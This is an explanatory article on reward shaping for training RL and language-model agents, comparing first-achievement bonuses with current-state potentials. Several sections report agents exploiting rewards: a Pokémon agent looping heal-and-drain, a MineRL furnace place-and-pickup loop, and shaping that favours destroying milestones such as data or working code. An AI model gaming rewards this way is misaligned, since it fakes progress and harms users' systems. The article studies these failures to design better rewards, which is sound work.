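ViStep-RL trains agents that see one image at a time. When the next image arrives, the previous one disappears along with any text the agent extracted from it, so the agent has to save what it will need later. In one episode, the agent reads the words "JAG", "owed" and "think" in three images and must later identify the image that contained "think". The episode has eight milestones: three readings, three memory records, one retrieval and the answer.

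A memory record counts only if its content is correct, it names the right image, and it cites the successful tool call that produced it. Each milestone depends on the milestones that supply its evidence. The verifier rechecks these dependencies after every action. If a record has been deleted or corrupted, the verifier withdraws credit from it and everything that relied on it.

The potential depends on the history of tool calls as well as the current state, because the verifier checks both. The training reward also gives permanent credit for each required record a search has returned. Suppose the agent has completed everything except the answer and then corrupts one record. The number of verified milestones falls from seven to five, because the retrieval relied on that record. But the training reward subtracts only one milestone's worth of credit, because the search had already returned all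 three records. The agent also receives a fixed penalty for errors such as failed tool calls and wrong answers.

ViStep-RL evaluates each action by its immediate reward, and an action with a negative reward always becomes less likely. In the original migration without prerequisites, this would discourage the necessary shutdown at step 3. Tev's method would add up the rewards from step 3 onwards, −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, and compare that sum with the sums from other attempts.

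Chen, Qin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent satisfied every requirement, including the evidence for its answer.

| Progress reward | Main test (500 episodes) | Held-out test (200 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in potential | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| Change in potential, without prerequisites | 25.2% | 14.5% |
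| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Current potential at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |

Rewarding the change beat rewarding the current level by 3.2 points on the main test, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6. That interval accounts for the choice of test episodes but not differences between training runs. Rewarding the current level did slightly worse than giving no progress reward.

Chen, Qin and colleagues show how rewarding the current state could favor an agent that stops before finishing. In a task with four equal milestones and ten steps, an agent that completes three milestones in the first step and then waits earns 0.75 at every step, or 7.5 in total. An agent that progresses steadily and finishes at step ten earns only 5.5. Rewarding the change in state instead gives the first agent a total of 0.75 and the second 1.

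The evidence for the other design choices is weaker. The agent trained with the progress reward completed ten more episodes out of 500 than the agent trained without it, but verified a slightly smaller share of individual milestones (51.8% against 54.1%). Removing the prerequisites reduced the number of completed episodes by three, which could easily be chance. The benefit of the progress reward was larger for a 7-billion-parameter model, which completed 60.0% of 200 episodes with the full progress reward and 53.5% when only the final answer was rewarded.

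Neither Tev's ablation nor ViStep-RL's includes a first-achievement bonus, so neither shows which of the two rules works better. The rules give different rewards only when an agent loses a milestone, and this may be rare. In a sample of 327 ALFWorld attempts, DARS gave an average of 3.8 nonzero rewards per attempt, and 2.6% of those rewards were negative, or about one negative reward per ten attempts. In an environment like that, the two rules would give identical rewards in most attempts, so measuring a difference between them would take many attempts.

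## What each rule rewards over a whole episode

What an agent learns from losing a milestone depends partly on how the training program treats the end of the episode. If the program sets the terminal potential to zero, neither milestone rule changes which policies are best. If it keeps the last potential, the two rules train agents for different goals.

### Adding up the rewards

Let Φ₀ be the potential at the start of an episode and Φ₁, Φ₂, Φ₃ and so on the potentials after each step. Discounted to the start, the shaping rewards add up to

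(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same power of γ, once added and once subtracted. These terms cancel, so after T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path. For an episode of a given length, only the first and last potentials matter. The derivation doesn't assume anything about what Φ depends on, so it holds for both the ever-reached count N and the held count H.

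### Setting the terminal potential to zero

If Φ(end) is zero, the sum is −Φ(start), which the agent cannot influence. The reward for the last step then cancels all the credit the agent still has. With γ = 1, the rewards for the five steps of the server migration become +1, +1, 0, +1 and −3 under the first-achievement bonus, and +1, +1, −1, +1 and −2 under the current-state potential. Both add up to zero, even if the agent stops at step 4 with the service down.

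*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what can go wrong when terminal states have nonzero potential. In its example, an agent can end an episode in one of two states. The correct one gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the wrong one gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. Starting from a potential of 0, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for the correct ending and 1,000γ for the wrong one, so it prefers the wrong one whenever γ is above 10/99.

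An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the last step. Grześ points out that this only moves the problem back a step, because the states just before the two endings can have equally misleading potentials. Setting the terminal potential to zero works because it cancels the shaping reward given on earlier steps.

An ending here means any point where the episode stops, including a time limit. An agent on a long computing task might submit its work, use up its allowed steps or fill its context window, and the program has to set the potential to zero in each case. The same state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode.

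### Why the best policies stay the same

The proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* uses the value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This value equals the expected immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

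Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for a task with the shaping reward added, so the new values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same subtraction works for any policy's values, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) extends the result to potentials that depend on the list of states visited so far. Its potential is a constant times the number of subgoals achieved, which is essentially N. The argument is similar. The agent's history is already fixed when it chooses an action, so the history's potential lowers the value of every available action equally.

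However, their proof assumes an episode that never ends, so it leaves out the terminal potential. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, cover history potentials and episode endings together. They show that from any step t onwards, shaping changes the return by

γ^(T−t)Φ(end) − Φ(now)

The best policies stay the same if the expected value of this expression does not depend on the action at step t. For both milestone rules, Φ(now) is fixed before the agent acts, so setting Φ(end) to zero is enough to meet this condition.

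Okudo and Yamada also write the value Q as a function of the current state alone, although their potential depends on the history. An algorithm that learns such values needs a state that includes the milestones already reached. Otherwise it averages over different histories, as it does when part of a transcript is missing. If the agent had never started the service in half of the cases where it finds the service down, starting it appears to earn 0.5 on average, while stopping it appears to lose nothing. Each cycle of stopping and restarting then appears to gain 0.5, although it actually earns zero.

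One experiment in the original shaping paper included such a record. An agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the state stored which flags it had collected. The potential depended on the number of flags collected, so it was a function of the state with this record included, but a function of the agent's history if the state was only its grid position.

The shaping rewards over a whole episode still sum to −Φ(start) when the history is hidden from the agent, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same constant. Hidden history causes a problem only when an algorithm uses its estimates for the next state to update its estimates for the current one.

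### What shaping still does for learning

Algorithms that learn from these next-state estimates are also the ones that benefit from shaping with a zero terminal potential. Wiewiora proved that, for such algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with higher value estimates for high-potential states. A current-state potential makes the new state look worse as soon as the agent deletes a file, whereas with a first-achievement bonus the agent has to learn from later rewards that the deletion was harmful.

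Subtracting rewards at the end of an episode can also mislead an agent early in training. Forbes and colleagues, who study a method that gives extra rewards during an episode and subtracts their total at the last step, warn that the agent may at first learn to treat late parts of the episode as bad and early parts as good, and then have to unlearn this. A first-achievement bonus is subtracted entirely at the last step, whereas a current-state potential has already subtracted the reward for any milestones the agent lost.

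If the terminal potential is zero, neither rule gives group-relative training a useful signal. Attempts that start from the same state have the same total shaping reward, so subtracting the group average removes it. Scoring each step by the rewards from that step onwards does not help. With γ = 1, those rewards add up to −Φ(now), which was fixed before the agent acted, so they can't show whether the action was good.

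### Keeping the terminal potential

If the program keeps the terminal potential and γ = 1, the rewards from the current-state potential sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start) over the episode. When no milestones are true at the start, this total rewards the number of milestones that hold at the end, whereas the first-achievement bonus rewards the number the agent ever reached. With the current-state potential, the agent can undo milestones without lowering its total, as long as it restores them before the end.

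With γ below 1, the return also depends on the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a final potential of 3 is worth 2.85 if the episode ends after 5 steps and 1.82 if it ends after 50. An agent that expects no further progress therefore has a reason to stop early under either rule.

Keeping the terminal potential gives up policy invariance, but it lets group-relative training learn from groups in which every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Hu and colleagues calculate that 66% of groups of eight fail entirely when p is 5%, and 92% when p is 1%. When success is the only reward, groups in which every attempt succeeds also provide no training signal. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) therefore gives the probability of a wasted group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, and notes that the group size needed to avoid wasted groups grows roughly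 as 1/p. At p = 1%, a group needs 69 attempts before it is more likely than not to contain a success.

This is why Hu and colleagues keep the terminal potential in Tev. In one group of eight attempts at the retail database task, two agents submitted incomplete databases, five ran out of context, and the eighth built a complete database but never submitted it. All eight scored zero on the final test. With the terminal potential, the eighth agent still earned 0.25, compared with 1.25 for a successful submission.

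When every attempt in a group fails, only the potential distinguishes them. Tev multiplies the potential by λ = 0.25, but if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, λ cancels and partial progress has as much influence as success would. Hu and colleagues consider this safe because their potential measures real progress. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that GRPO agents collapsed when they received a reward for their own predictions, also calculated as a difference, and every attempt in a group failed. It recommends subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation.

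### Progressive point matching

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) use a history potential for mathematical reasoning. They divide a reference solution into reasoning points, such as a lemma or an intermediate value, and reward the model for each new point it reaches. The set of reached points never shrinks, so this is a first-achievement bonus. They argue that progress in a proof cannot be lost because the model can always return to a lemma it has already derived. This argument does not carry over to a server, where the model may be unable to return to an earlier state.

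Fu and colleagues also keep the terminal potential for failed attempts. They count a point as reached once the model has reached everything that depends on it, to avoid penalising a model that finds a different route. A model that reaches the final answer therefore gets full credit for all n points, even if it skipped some.

They prove that if some policy reaches the answer with certainty, this reward has the same best policies as a reward for the final answer alone. The total reward cannot exceed n, and only an attempt that reaches the answer gets n, so a policy has the maximum expected reward exactly when it always succeeds.

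If no policy always succeeds, rewarding partial progress can favour a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose a problem is worth ten points. One policy solves it half the time and otherwise earns nothing, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Another solves it 40% of the time and otherwise earns nine points, for an expected reward of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4. Training would favour the second policy.

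Rewarding partial progress can still be useful in this situation. Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt. The original model never succeeded within that limit. When later allowed 16,000 tokens, the trained model did better than one trained with a limit of 8,000. The 8,000-token model had learned to guess early. Fu and colleagues suggest that the 4,000-token model had no incentive to do this because all of its reward came from intermediate points.

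### A group of four failed attempts

Suppose four agents attempt a task with four milestones and all fail. The first reaches every milestone and then undoes three. The other three stop after reaching three, two and one milestones, without losing any. The table shows the scores GRPO gives each attempt if the program keeps the terminal potential and γ = 1.

| Attempt | Ever reached (N) | Held at the end (H) | Score with first-achievement bonus | Score with current-state potential |
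|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | +1.34 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | +0.45 | +1.51 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −0.45 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.34 | −0.90 |

N has an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so the first attempt scores (4 − 2.5) / 1.12 = +1.34, the best in the group. H has an average of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so the same attempt scores (1 − 1.75) / 0.83 = −0.90, which ties for worst.

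GRPO applies an attempt's score to all of its actions, so the first-achievement bonus makes the destructive action more likely, along with the useful ones before it. The current-state potential makes the destructive action less likely, but it also discourages the work that reached all four milestones. It gives the first and fourth attempts the same score, although the first agent showed it could do far more of the task.

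### When partial progress outweighs success

A kept potential can also make training favour a policy that succeeds less often. Hu and colleagues derive a limit on the gap in success rate. In Tev, a successful attempt earns 1 + λ, and a failed one earns λ times its final potential, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose policy 1 succeeds with probability p₁ and policy 2 with a higher probability p₂.

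The comparison is most favourable to policy 1 if its failures all end with a potential of 1 and those of policy 2 all end with 0. The expected rewards are then p₁(1 + λ) + (1 − p₁)λ for policy 1 and p₂(1 + λ) for policy 2. Policy 1 comes out ahead only if

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁) / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is at most λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 for λ = 0.25. A policy that succeeds at least 20 percentage points more often therefore always has the higher expected reward.

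The derivation requires only that the potential lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 after a success. The limit therefore applies to both milestone rules if we divide N or H by the number of milestones and success requires all of them to hold at the end. If an attempt can succeed with some milestones unreached or lost, the worst case is slightly larger, because a success might earn only 1 and the gap can then be anything below λ (0.25).

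Although the limit is the same, the two rules can favour different policies. Suppose policy 1 succeeds 30% of the time and, when it fails, has reached all four milestones but undone three of them. Policy 2 succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise stops after one milestone.

| Policy | Success rate | Expected reward with first-achievement bonus | Expected reward with current-state potential |
|---|---|---|---|
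| 1 (careless) | 30% | 0.550 | 0.419 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.538 | 0.538 |

The first-achievement bonus slightly favours policy 1, the careless one, while the current-state potential clearly favours policy 2. But the current-state potential can also favour the less successful policy. If policy 1's failed episodes ended with three of the four milestones still in place and policy 2's ended with none, policy 1 would earn 0.506 and policy 2 would earn 0.500.

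Progressive point matching allows much larger gaps. With ten points, a success earns 10 and a failure can earn up to 9. This is equivalent to a reward of 1 for success and λ = 9 for partial progress, so the limit is 0.9 instead of 0.2.

A smaller λ tightens the limit on expected rewards but may not shrink each training update. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, λ has no effect on updates from groups in which every attempt fails. Most groups may fail entirely early in training on a hard task, so most of the learning can come from the potential, however small λ is.

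### Scoring individual steps

Scoring each step separately can distinguish useful actions from harmful ones in the same attempt. In the group of four, suppose each attempt lasts five steps and the agents reach their milestones one per step, starting at step 1. The first agent then destroys three milestones at step 5. The table shows the first agent's score for each action when the algorithm subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The columns headed "from this step onwards" follow Tev's method.

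| Step of attempt 1 | Bonus: whole episode | Bonus: from this step onwards | Current state: whole episode | Current state: from this step onwards | Current state: this step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaches a milestone | +1.50 | +1.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 2. Reaches a milestone | +1.50 | +1.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 3. Reaches a milestone | +1.50 | +1.25 | −0.75 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
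| 4. Reaches a milestone | +1.50 | +0.75 | −0.75 | −1.50 | +0.75 |
| 5. Destroys three milestones | +1.50 | 0 | −0.75 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

With the first-achievement bonus, scoring steps separately stops the algorithm from reinforcing the destructive action, but nothing discourages that action. With the current-state potential, the destructive action gets the lowest score. If the score includes later rewards, the useful step 4 also scores badly because the destruction came right after it. This effect should average out over many attempts, since other agents will take the same step without destroying anything afterwards.

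ViStep-RL counts only the immediate reward, which separates the useful steps from the harmful one most clearly here but would also penalise a necessary shutdown.

Two attempts that end in the same state get the same total reward, but their individual steps can score differently depending on when they made progress, so it matters which average the steps are compared with. When Hu and colleagues used an average over whole attempts instead of the average at the same step, Tev's mean score fell from 0.29 to 0.28, and its mean best score in five attempts fell from 0.40 to 0.35. They explain that later steps have less reward left to earn, so those steps look worse than average even when the agent acts well.

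Fu and colleagues compared scoring whole attempts with scoring parts of them, using the same progress reward. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic mathematics problems of increasing length and split each attempt into four segments.

| Training reward | Solved, length 8 | Solved, length 16 | Solved, length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
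| Progress, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, one score per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, one score per attempt worked better. On the longest, it was no better than rewarding the final answer alone, while scoring segments roughly doubled the success rate. Fu and colleagues give a theoretical reason. If the model reaches each of n points with probability p once it has the prerequisites, the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks as p^(n/2) for a final-answer reward and as 1/√n for progress scored once per attempt. With p = 0.8, going from 20 points to 40 cuts the ratio by a factor of about 9 for the final-answer reward and 1.4 for the progress reward. Scoring each turn separately does better still. Under their assumptions, the ratio then shrinks no faster than 1/log n, and it can grow when the points are independent.

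## Events, lasting conditions and resources that are used up

Designers have to decide for each milestone whether losing it should reduce the agent's reward. In the server migration, the job has failed if a service is down at the end. But if the agent copies the data as a compressed archive, unpacks it and then deletes it, nothing is wrong, even though the milestone "the archive is on the new machine" has gone from true to false.

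### Three kinds of milestone

Milestones fall into three kinds:

- An event cannot be undone. Examples are sending a message or finding out a fact.
- A condition has to hold at the end of the task. Examples are that the tests pass or the service runs.
- A means helps the agent reach something else, and the agent may give it up afterwards. Examples are a key, a temporary file, or wood that the agent turns into planks.

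A milestone that is an event stays true once it has happened. For any other milestone, a designer can ask whether the task could still count as done if the milestone were false at the end. If it could, the milestone is a resource that can be used up, and otherwise it is a lasting condition.

Whether a milestone is an event, a lasting condition or a means depends on its wording and on the task. "The agent has obtained a log" is an event, but "the agent is holding a log" is usually a means. An archive is a means in a migration but a lasting condition when the task is to make a backup.

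Some apparent events can also be undone. One quest in the video game Pokémon Red requires three interactions in a fixed order inside a house, and the game resets them if the player leaves before finishing all three (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025, *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*).

### "At some time" and "at the end"

In the backward-looking notation used earlier, ◇p means that p has been true at some point up to now. At the last step of an episode, a designer can check either ◇p or p. The two differ only if the agent reached the milestone and has since lost it, in which case ◇p is true and p is false.

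If γ = 1 and the program keeps the terminal potential, the first-achievement bonus counts the milestones that pass the first check, and the current-state potential counts those that pass the second check. The bonus therefore suits milestones that the task requires at some point, and the potential suits milestones that it requires at the end.

| Kind of milestone | First-achievement bonus | Current-state potential |
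|---|---|---|
| Event | Correct | Correct if the program checks for the event itself |
| Condition | Agent keeps the credit after a loss | Correct |
| Means | Correct unless the agent loses it before using it | Agent loses the credit when it gives the means up |

The qualification for events matters when a program detects an event by the traces it leaves. If the program searches a log file to check whether a message was sent, the potential falls when the agent clears the log, even though the message was sent.

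For a condition, the error comes from the bonus, which the agent keeps even if the service crashes a minute after it starts.

When a milestone is only a means of reaching a later one, the potential is what causes the error. Suppose a robot has to go through a doorway to reach a desk, and being at each place is worth one point. The held count is 1 in the doorway, 0 in the next room and 1 at the desk. A robot that stops in the doorway therefore earns as much as one that reaches the desk, and more than one that runs out of time a step away from it. With the first-achievement bonus, the robot that reaches the desk earns 2 and the other two earn 1 each.

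GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* describes a similar problem that the programmer Peter Whidden had with an earlier Pokémon Red agent. Whidden rewarded the agent based on the total level of the creatures in its active party. At a Pokémon Center, where players heal their party, the agent used a computer to put several creatures into storage, which sharply reduced the total level and lost the agent a large amount of reward. It then avoided Pokémon Centers, and so never healed its party, until Whidden changed the reward.

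### Items that crafting uses up

In Minecraft, making a tool uses up the materials it is made from. MineRL, a set of training environments built on the game, includes a task called ObtainDiamond. According to MineRL's *General Information*, the agent gets a reward only the first time it obtains each of 12 items in an episode, with rewards from 1 point for a log to 1,024 for a diamond.

The table compares this rule with a current-state potential that gives the same number of points for each type of item in the agent's inventory.

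| What the agent does | First-achievement bonus | Current-state potential |
|---|---|---|
| Chops three logs | +1 | +1 |
| Turns them all into planks | +2 | +1 |
| Makes a crafting table from some of the planks | +4 | +4 |
| Makes sticks from some of the planks | +4 | +4 |
| Places the table on the ground to use it | 0 | −4 |
| Makes a wooden pickaxe | +8 | +8 |
| Total | 19 | 14 |

The potential subtracts a point for using up the logs and four for placing the table, although the agent needs both steps to make the pickaxe.

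If the potential counts every unit, finishing the task can even lower the agent's total. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a Minecraft agent with rewards of 8/3 for each diamond, 1/16 for each stick and 8 for a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks to make. If the designers had used these values in a current-state potential, making the pickaxe would have earned

8 − 3 × 8/3 − 2 × 1/16 = −0.125

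VPT avoids this by rewarding the agent for gathering items and not charging it for using them.

*SEIHAI* (2021), an entry in a MineRL competition, points out a different weakness of rewarding only the first item of each type. The agent needs several units of basic materials but gets no reward for any after the first. VPT therefore rewards most items up to a set quantity, such as 8 logs, 20 planks and 1 crafting table. This is still a first-achievement bonus if we treat "first log", "second log" and so on as separate milestones.

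There is little evidence on how much this helps. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) gave a reward for each needed item, up to the required amount, and also trained a separate agent for each item. The mean score on ObtainDiamond rose from 3.8 to 4.5, which is within the reported variation. They did not test the reward separately.

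If rewards for gathering items have no limit, an agent can collect them repeatedly without making progress. Version 0.2.4 of MineRL mistakenly gave a reward whenever the number of furnaces in the inventory rose from 0 to 1. An agent could place its furnace, break it and pick it up again for 32 points each time. The developers fixed this in the next version.

A first-achievement bonus can also encourage an agent to leave behind something it will need again. After making a wooden pickaxe, VPT's agent could earn its next reward fastest by leaving the crafting table and digging straight down for stone. But it needed a table again to make a stone pickaxe, so taking the table along would have been better. A potential based on the current inventory would have rewarded the agent for picking the table up.

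Researchers can also evaluate agents by the items they obtain at any point in an episode. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that its agent, Dreamer 4, obtained a log in 99.1% of 1,000 episodes of the diamond task, an iron pickaxe in 29.0% and a diamond in 0.7%. Checking only the final inventory would undercount logs, because a successful agent turns them into planks.

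### Health and money

Games often treat health differently from items because health can fall and recover many times. Crafter, the survival game described earlier, rewards each achievement only once, but it rewards every gain in health and penalizes every loss. It also tracks food, water and rest, which affect the reward mainly through health. An agent earns an achievement the first time it eats a cow. Later meals earn nothing directly, but an agent that runs out of food starts to lose health.

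In Hafner's design, a new achievement earns more reward than dying loses. An agent with full health that dies just after unlocking one gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 overall. Dying usually ends its chance of further achievements, but near the end of an episode there may be none left within reach. *Minecraft Diamond Env*, a software package for the diamond task, has a similar rule but gives health less weight. It awards 1 point for each of 12 items and adds or subtracts 0.01 for each health point gained or lost.

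Pleines and colleagues rewarded their Pokémon agent when its party gained health but did not penalize it for losing health. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, one of three possible starting creatures, learned to exploit this. They fought wild creatures that drained Bulbasaur's health, and Bulbasaur drained it back, so it could heal almost endlessly. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle. The Bulbasaur agents never reached the second gym's city, but without the healing reward, 26% of Bulbasaur attempts reached it.

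However, removing the healing reward generally made agents that started with other creatures perform worse, partly because they stopped visiting Pokémon Centers. Penalizing lost health would have removed the net reward from repeatedly losing and regaining it while still rewarding the agent for healing, but Pleines and colleagues did not test this.

Players usually collect money in order to spend it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played the team game Dota 2. Each character earned 0.006 points per unit of gold and kept those points after spending or losing the gold. If spending had cancelled the reward, buying an item for 1,000 gold would have taken away 6 points, more than the 5 points for winning the game.

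The system based its health reward on the change in a curved score, so losing the last tenth of a character's health reduced the reward by about 0.44 points, while losing the first tenth reduced it by 0.10. All rewards except the one for winning shrank as the game went on, so a loss of health and a later recovery did not cancel exactly. The paper describes the reward as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping and notes that that method's guarantees do not apply.

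### Choosing a rule for each milestone

A designer can combine the two rules in one potential:

Φ = (weights of events and means reached so far) + (weights of conditions that hold now)

The agent receives the change in Φ at each step. Since Φ is a history potential, the earlier results about episode totals and terminal potentials still apply.

Suppose a migration has four milestones worth one point each. An archive of the data is a resource that is used up, the unpacked data and the running service are lasting conditions, and a message to the operator is an event.

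| What happens | First-achievement bonus | Current-state potential | Combined potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies the archive | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Agent unpacks the data | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Agent deletes the archive | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent starts the service | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Agent messages the operator | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Service crashes | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The first-achievement bonus ignores the crash, and the current-state potential charges the agent for tidying up. The combined potential charges only for the crash.

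But an agent that deletes the archive before unpacking it would also keep its point. The designer can fix this by rewarding the condition "the archive is on the machine or the data is unpacked". The agent then loses a point if it deletes the archive before unpacking it, but not if it does so afterwards. If it later deletes the data as well, it loses two points, which is reasonable because it has to repeat both steps.

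The same approach works for the doorway ("the robot is in the doorway or beyond it") and for the crafting table ("the table is within reach or the agent has made every tool that needs it"). It requires no record of the episode, but the designer has to know in advance what each milestone is for.

### Fiatlux: changing a light bulb

*Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) uses several reward rules in one benchmark and explains the choices. The benchmark simulates a humanoid robot that has to place a stepladder under a light fixture, climb up, remove the old bulb, put it in a crate and fit a new one. An episode can last 24 minutes, or 72,000 steps.

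Four subgoals each have a progress potential. For three of them, it is the share of the starting distance that the robot has covered:

Φ = (starting distance − current distance) / starting distance

The program keeps the result between 0 and 1. Dividing by the starting distance makes arrival worth the same wherever the objects start. The old bulb starts in the socket, so its removal potential instead rises with its distance from the socket and reaches 1 at 10 centimetres.

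The robot receives the weighted change in each potential, plus a bonus the first time it completes each subgoal.

| Subgoal | Most the robot can earn from progress | Completion bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder under the fixture | 5 | 2 |
| Old bulb out of the socket | 5 | 3 |
| Old bulb in the crate | 10 | 5 |
| New bulb in the socket | 10 | 5 |
| Whole task | – | 10 |

A perfect attempt earns at most 55 points. The robot receives each completion bonus only once, because a fitted bulb stays in its socket and a bonus at every step would reward waiting instead of finishing.

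Bushuyeu and colleagues reward progress through changes in potential so that the total reflects where the episode ended instead of the best point it reached. They contrast this with a separate climbing task, where the robot earns a reward only when it exceeds its greatest height so far. They argue that if disposal used that rule, a robot could carry the old bulb almost to the crate, drop it and keep nearly all the reward for progress.

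This example separates the two rules less clearly than suggested, because the potential measures the distance from the bulb to the crate. If a bulb lands beside the crate, the robot keeps most of the credit for that bulb under either rule. It loses reward because it misses the completion bonuses and gets a separate penalty for dropping the bulb.

The rules do give different totals if the bulb ends up farther from the socket than the closest point it reached. Suppose the new bulb starts 4 metres from the socket. The robot brings it to within 0.4 metres, earning 9 of the 10 progress points, and then drops it from the ladder. If the episode ends with the bulb 2.4 metres from the socket, the robot ends with 4 points under a reward for the change in potential and 9 under a reward for the best distance.

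In the climbing task, a fall ends the episode and has its own penalty, so Bushuyeu and colleagues see no need to take back the reward for height. Rewarding only new heights also prevents the robot from earning more by climbing the same section again. But the weights are 500 per metre climbed and 200 for a fall, so, ignoring the smaller terms, a robot that climbs one metre and falls still scores 300 more than one that stays on the ground.

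The ladder is a means by the test above, because success requires only the new bulb in the socket and the old one in the crate. Fiatlux still gives it a current-state potential, so the robot would lose up to 5 points by moving the ladder away after fitting the bulb. This should rarely matter, since the robot has no need to move the ladder before the episode ends.

Fiatlux evaluates robots by a different rule from the one it provides for training. It splits the task into 12 subtasks, each with a list of requirements, and gives partial credit based on the largest number of requirements the robot met at any one moment, not counting those already met at the start. This is a version of the best-so-far count M. A robot that moved randomly scored 0.33 on putting the old bulb in the crate without ever succeeding. Bushuyeu and colleagues report no results from training a robot with their reward, so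 their argument for it rests on reasoning about what it rewards.

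## Damage that is never repaired

With a first-achievement bonus, an agent can reach a condition that is meant to last, such as a running service, then destroy it and still finish the episode with full credit. The most destructive of the four failed attempts compared earlier got the highest score this way.

This can happen through carelessness. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes failed attempts at a web-scraping task in which the agent often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue and kept editing. In some attempts, a new error then broke the script. If "the script works" is a milestone, the bonus gives the agent a point for the early version and deducts nothing for the broken one.

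An accident can even earn a point. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), a robot lost its grip on a bowl containing an onion while putting the bowl into a microwave. The onion landed on the turntable and the bowl on the floor. If the milestones are "the onion is in the bowl" and "the onion is in the microwave", the accident makes the first false and the second true, so the first-achievement bonus gives +1 and the current-state potential gives 0.

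### Why the bonus does not discourage damage

Under the one-time bonus, an action that destroys a milestone earns 0, the same as an action that does nothing. The agent has a reason to avoid the damage only if the damage would block a milestone it has not yet reached. For example, an agent that still needs the data to test a new configuration would miss a later point if it deleted the data. Once the agent has reached every milestone that depends on the data, deleting it does not reduce the agent's reward, so the bonus gives the least protection late in an episode.

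The one-time bonus can favour damage that saves time. Suppose an agent can install a configuration with one command that also overwrites the data, or with four commands that leave the data alone. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth 1 for the quick route and 0.97 for the careful one. A reward equal to the change in the number of milestones held is worth 0 for the quick route, because losing the data cancels the gain from the installation, and 0.97 for the careful one.

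The first-achievement bonus also cannot protect anything that was already in order when the agent started. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a directory but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. A designer could add the milestone "the user's files are intact", which is true from the start. Overwriting the files then loses the agent a point under a current-state potential, but the milestone never affects the reward under a first-achievement bonus because it already counts as reached when the episode begins.

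### How often agents break working code

The best measurement so far comes from Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive programming requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent handles the requests in order, starting each one in a new conversation but with the code it left after the previous one. After each request, a separate program runs hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but the agent never learns the results. They tested ten models, with eight attempts at each chain.

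In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a test failed after it had passed. The test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Attempts where all tests pass at the end | Attempts where a passing test broke | New test failures repaired at the next request | Repaired after a message that verification failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
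| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 22.9% | 30.1% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 35.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 30.1% | 15.7% | 49.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

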